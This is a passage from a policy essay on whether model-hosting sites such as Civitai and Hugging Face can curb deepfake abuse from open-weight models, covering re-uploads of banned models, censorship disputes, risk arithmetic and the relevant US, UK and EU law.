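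404 Media found the copies with the help of Wagner and Cetinic, who supplied a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes. It put the number of deleted models at 50,000 or more, well above the 33,804 the two researchers had counted in January. Users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month at the end of 2024. At that rate, the total would have reached about 44,000 by late May. The remainder may be models that Civitai had not flagged before.

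If both figures are right, about a tenth of the deleted models were back online within two months, on a larger and better-known site. The true share was probably higher, because the reporter could find only models the archivists had listed, and they were still adding more. People could also have put copies on other sites or shared them privately.

404 Media gave no download figures for the models after the move, so we do not know how many people used the copies. Such models can reach a large audience on Hugging Face, where the 197 that *Deepfakes on Demand* identified before the ban had a total of about 78,000 downloads a month. But those had names or descriptions that showed whom they depicted. To find the re-uploaded ones, a user had to know that the index existed. This probably kept out many people who had simply typed a name into Civitai's search box, but it would have done little to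 stop the Telegram group. The ban also did not affect the copies already on people's computers after nearly 15 million downloads.

Hugging Face could have used the same hashes that led users to the mirrors to help remove them. With the researchers' list, the company could have searched its files for exact matches without running any models or judging anyone's intentions. Uploaders could have evaded the search by altering each file slightly, since any change produces a different hash, but they would then have had to update their index too. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

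Other hosts were also tightening their rules at the same time. Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. People could still train their own real-person models, but that took photographs, suitable hardware and some patience, whereas previously they could just download one.

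It is hard to tell how the changes affected Civitai. In *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a user calculated that people published 12 per cent fewer generated images and videos in the first four days of July than in the same days of the previous four months. But the period was short and included a US public holiday, and the drop could have come from the loss of card payments rather than the new rules.

### Civitai in late 2026

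Civitai resumed card payments in October 2025, but only on Civitai Green, its safe-for-work version, which it turned into a separate site with its own currency (Civitai, 2025). Adult content stayed on civitai.com. Civitai credited the deal with Stripe, the payment company, to its moderation, which it now called "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center".

By autumn 2026, Civitai had since moved to two sites, civitai.com, which blocks mature content, and civitai.red, which allows it, according to the company's weekly announcements, reproduced in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). A model can have a separate title, description and cover on each site, but the files and download counts are shared, so the split separates audiences and payments more than models. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) dates the split to April 2026 and says civitai.red takes only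 cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor trying to win over Civitai's users, and Civitai's announcements don't confirm either detail.

Visitors from the United Kingdom lost access to Civitai on 25 July 2025, according to a list of closures and blocks connected with the country's Online Safety Act. The restriction was still listed when Wagner and Cetinic checked that December. It is unclear whether the split has changed this for either site.

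Civitai updated its terms for both sites in October 2026. The changes it announced concern minors. The terms now explicitly prohibit violence against them, and those for civitai.com ban sexual content involving them "in any style", which clearly includes drawings. The announcement mentions no loosening of the rule on real people. Later that month Civitai opened a new appeals form, and the owner of a removed model now gets a link to the appeal for that model.

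Civitai also began refusing uploads of files that were already live under another creator's name. It did this to stop people from copying each other's work, but the same kind of check could catch re-uploads of a deleted real-person model if Civitai kept a record of the file.

Such a check would not catch a newly trained model, and users can still pay for those through bounties. In November 2026 Civitai also added a service for hiring a creator directly, for example to make a LoRA, with payment held until the customer accepts the work. Moderators will have to spot requests for real people in both bounties and direct hires. Ghosh and colleagues still found bounties for real people on the site when they wrote their paper, which came out in January 2026, eight months after the flat ban.

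## Whether hosts can and should be used to govern open weights

Thousands of the models Civitai banned were back online within two months. Some researchers still think hosts can prevent a good deal of harm, even though copies survive. Others would rather control models before release or punish people who misuse them. Some also object that private companies should not be making these decisions, however well removal works.

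### The case for acting through hosts

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for using hosts. Open models pass from a few developers through a few hosting sites to many people who modify them, build apps on them or make images at home, so the hosts are a chokepoint. Many of the people who make NCII are teenagers, and a teenager who can't find a working tool in a few minutes may well give up. Opponents of open models are not the only people who hold this view, since co-author Stella Biderman works at EleutherAI, which made and openly released GPT-J.

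Bouchaud and Semenzin similarly believe it would be "a substantial mitigation" if Hugging Face automatically tested whether Spaces can produce NCII.

Gorwa and Veale are more cautious. They think hosts could become a careful and fair point of control, but only with outside help, because no host can check every model for every harm. They suggest hosts employ people to look for harmful models and adopt "evidence packs", standard templates that set out what a complainant must show.

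### The case for control elsewhere

In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. Someone soon put it on BitTorrent, where people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for a company to delete. Later that year, the developers of Shoggoth used similar technology to build a model marketplace that nobody could moderate.

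Models also reappear on ordinary websites. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an app for undressing women in photographs, in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found several there in autumn 2023. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, compare the moderation of single platforms to "whac-a-mole" and give the move from Civitai to Hugging Face as an example. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, list 11 kinds of technology that support AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, from training datasets to payment processors, and model-hosting sites are only one of them. Ding and colleagues don't want to give up on hosts, but they think separate efforts against one kind of technology at a time achieve little.

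If nobody can recall a model, its developer has the last good chance to make it safer. The developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, or train the finished model so that it can no longer make them. It can also let people use the model on its own servers first, and publish the weights only after seeing how they misuse it.

The best-known example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI trained on data with adult images filtered out. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 sexual models on Civitai based on the 2.x versions and 37,075 based on the unfiltered 1.x versions. That gap overstates the filter's effect, because by their figures 1.x also had about 80 times as many non-sexual models. It had more of both because most people stayed with the older version, in some cases for its ability to make sexual images. Developers therefore face much the same problem as hosts, since releasing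 a safer model does not remove the earlier one.

Developers also have to be willing. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open video models and found that all but one contained very little about preventing NCII. They wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

The other alternative is to punish people who make or share NCII, whichever site they got the model from. Qiwei and colleagues describe enforcement of such laws as insufficient, costly and reactive, and say victims often have to discover the abuse themselves. After the United Kingdom criminalised sharing these images, abuse moved to encrypted apps and to platforms that ignore the law.

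### The case against hosts as judges

Hugging Face removed the Xi Jinping singing model in August 2023, citing the licence of SoftVC VITS, the voice-conversion software the model was based on. The licence forbids "religious and political activities", which, read literally, rules out satire of any politician. Hugging Face published a partly redacted takedown request, then revealed more of it after press coverage and said it had come from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were behind the request. A second model, named after Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi, disappeared without any published request. GitHub had received a similar demand from a Beijing industry association in 2021, and apparently left many of the listed projects available outside China.

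The dispute could easily recur, because Hugging Face's 2023 policy let it restrict anything that violated an "applicable License", and uploaders could choose or write almost any licence. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, is available only in Chinese and forbids users to break Chinese law. Hugging Face has itself promoted OpenRAIL licences, which forbid uses such as predicting criminality or making undeclared realistic images of people. To enforce these terms, moderators would have to decide what counts as "realistic", and they usually can't see what a user does with a downloaded model. Gorwa and Veale think a host should at most enforce a pre-approved list of licences with workable terms, which seems right.

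GitHub's experience with youtube-dl, a tool for downloading online videos, shows that a host can also misjudge what software does. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America told GitHub that the tool illegally bypassed YouTube's copy protection. GitHub removed it, then restored it after users protested, apparently on legal advice that the tool did not bypass any such protection. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. Gorwa and Veale counted more than forty later cases in which GitHub offered to connect a developer with legal help before removing anything. A smaller host could hardly afford this, and would be more likely to remove whatever a large company complained about.

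Payment firms, whose pressure led to Civitai's ban, explain their decisions even less. They don't have to consider satire or artistic use, and a user whose model disappears can't appeal to a card processor. Gorwa and Veale describe pressure through payments as an established way of dealing with sites that refuse to moderate. Such pressure is harder to justify when it sets detailed rules for a site that does moderate, even if the resulting rule is sometimes good.

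### Whether friction helps when copies survive

Kamachee and colleagues call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer it with evidence from digital piracy. They cite Smith, who concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Pirated copies remained available, but some people stopped bothering to look for them.

The comparison with piracy is useful but imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can rent it for a few dollars, whereas there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. Some people who want one will give up, but others will keep looking because they have nothing else to switch to.

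Events at X in the winter of 2025–26 are better evidence that many users are casual. Elon Musk posted a picture of an undressed woman made with Grok, the site's AI system. In the following week Grok received requests for 4.4 million images, up from about 311,000 the week before, according to Qiwei and colleagues. They cite an estimate that more than 3 million of the images were sexualised. Most of these users had presumably not been searching for a LoRA a week earlier, but used a tool that was already in front of them. The weights of Grok's image model are closed, however, so no rule at Hugging Face or Civitai would have affected these requests.

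Hosts have little effect on dedicated undressing websites either. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 providers of synthetic NCII whose websites had over 24 million visitors in September 2023. The visitors may be casual users, but a site's operator is more committed and needs to download a suitable model only once, so removing the model from a hub later makes no difference to those visitors.

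Friction therefore probably helps most where the host itself makes misuse easy, as with a Space that undresses people in photos or a LoRA that comes up in a search for an actress's name. It is likely to do much less to stop apps that already have their own copies of the models.

### Whether a host can recognise a harmful model

Names and descriptions identify some harmful models, but not reliably. In January 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image and video models using words that often appear in the names of abusive ones, such as "teen" and "petite". They got more than 26,000 results and warned that such words do not clearly show what a model is for. A host could use such a search to decide which models to inspect, but deleting every result would remove many harmless ones.

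Testing is more reliable when the question is narrow. Bouchaud and Semenzin's first test of image editors used a single request, "Same pose, same face, but topless", and anyone can see whether a model has complied. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale found little evidence that hosts could easily automate serious analysis of models. Bouchaud and Semenzin's automated test shows that this has changed for at least one kind of harm.

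Testing the uploaded file reveals less about what others can turn it into. A base model may refuse every sexual request but comply after someone adds a LoRA. Kamachee and colleagues argue that anyone assessing open weights should also try fine-tuning them for the harmful purpose, but none of the ten developers reported doing so. A host could hardly do this for millions of models, but it could do it for the few dozen most popular base models or require their developers to publish the results.

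### Who decides, and on what evidence

Evidence packs would move some of this work to the people who complain. Gorwa and Veale suggest separate templates for complaints about what a model can do and complaints about how people have misused it elsewhere. For a model that undresses people, a pack might identify the exact file and give the prompts, the settings and how many of 20 attempts succeeded. A moderator could then repeat the test in minutes. A complaint about the Xi model would have needed different evidence, such as proof of who owned the software and which term the uploader had broken.

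Packs could also exclude the people who most need help. A student who finds fake nudes of herself won't know which model made them, and she should not have to run it to find out. Hosts would need to accept simple reports from victims and have trained organisations assemble the evidence.

The uploader needs a way to respond as well. In the US copyright system, a user can send a counter-notice but must give their name, which may deter an anonymous satirist more than a company. A fair appeal would go to someone other than the moderator who made the decision, and would be open to a victim whose report the host rejected. Hugging Face's public discussion of GPT-4chan let both sides make their case, but it took senior staff time, and the company could not repeat it for thousands of LoRAs.

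### From deepfakes to dangerous general models

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people would download a model from a hub, but only 500 would find a mirror if the hub removed it. If harm is proportional to the number of users, as it roughly is with NCII, removal would prevent 95 per cent of the harm.

Now suppose that a general model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and that 1 in 1,000 downloaders could use it to cause a catastrophe. The chance that n downloaders include at least one such person is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is over 99.99 per cent for 10,000 downloaders and about 39 per cent for 500. The same removal that prevents 95 per cent of the deepfakes lowers this risk by only about 60 per cent.

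Even that is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that dangerous people give up as easily as everyone else. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to keep looking for a mirror. If half of these people persist, about five of the original ten still get the model, and the chance that at least one has it is back above 99 per cent.

The host would also have to act almost at once. GPT-4chan had 1,400 downloads before it was blocked. At the same invented rate, that would mean a 75 per cent chance that at least one dangerous person had a copy.

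It is also harder to agree on what to remove. Few people defend a LoRA that makes fake nudes of a named woman, but a model that finds flaws in software also helps people fix them. In 2021 GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server, which hacking groups were already attacking. Security researchers objected, since they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. After consulting users, GitHub settled on a narrow rule against using its servers to deliver malware in an active attack. A rule like that would do little to stop misuse of a model, because an attacker can download the model once and run it elsewhere.

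Hosts could still reduce ordinary cybercrime, where many low-skilled offenders each do some damage. For a model that could enable a catastrophe, the important decision comes before anyone publishes the weights, and the developer is in a much better position than a host to make it.

### What the law requires of hosts

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from most liability for what their users upload, though not from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. It probably protects a platform that hosts model files. Protection is less certain for images that a Space generates on the platform's own hardware, since a court might find that the platform helped create them.

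The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Ding and colleagues describe it as a law on taking down reported images. It can require a host to remove an explicit sample image from a model's page, but not the model that generated the image.

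UK law goes further on child abuse material. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers data that can be converted into an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would qualify. The law on sharing intimate images of adults covers only the images, not the models that can generate them. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to criminalise making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, and later announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools. Both measures target tools, so they could apply to model files, but probably not to a general base model designed for neither purpose.

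The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a notice-and-takedown system, in which a host becomes liable for illegal material if it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. The rule can apply to model files as well as images. But a notice counts only if a "diligent economic operator" could recognise the problem from it, and Gorwa and Veale doubt that a complaint would meet this test if verifying it took scientific analysis. Hosts must also give reasons for removals, and all but small companies must handle complaints about those removals. The strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which probably leaves out Hugging Face.

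The EU's AI Act has banned nudification systems since 2 December 2026. The ban, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits anyone from offering an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

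The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), published before the ban took effect, reports the argument that the ban would not address the problem because the tools are on Hugging Face and need not be apps. This argument is only partly right. A Space that undresses people on a plain request, with no filter, appears to be the kind of system the ban describes, and releasing it as open source does not exempt it. But the duty falls on the provider, normally whoever built the Space, and the ban's text does not name hosts. A LoRA that works only with a separate base model may not count as a "system".

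The ban may still affect hosts indirectly. Hugging Face could become liable under the Digital Services Act if it leaves an illegal Space up after receiving a precise notice about it. Gorwa and Veale note that market surveillance authorities can also order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has started slowly. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). On the first day, nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026).
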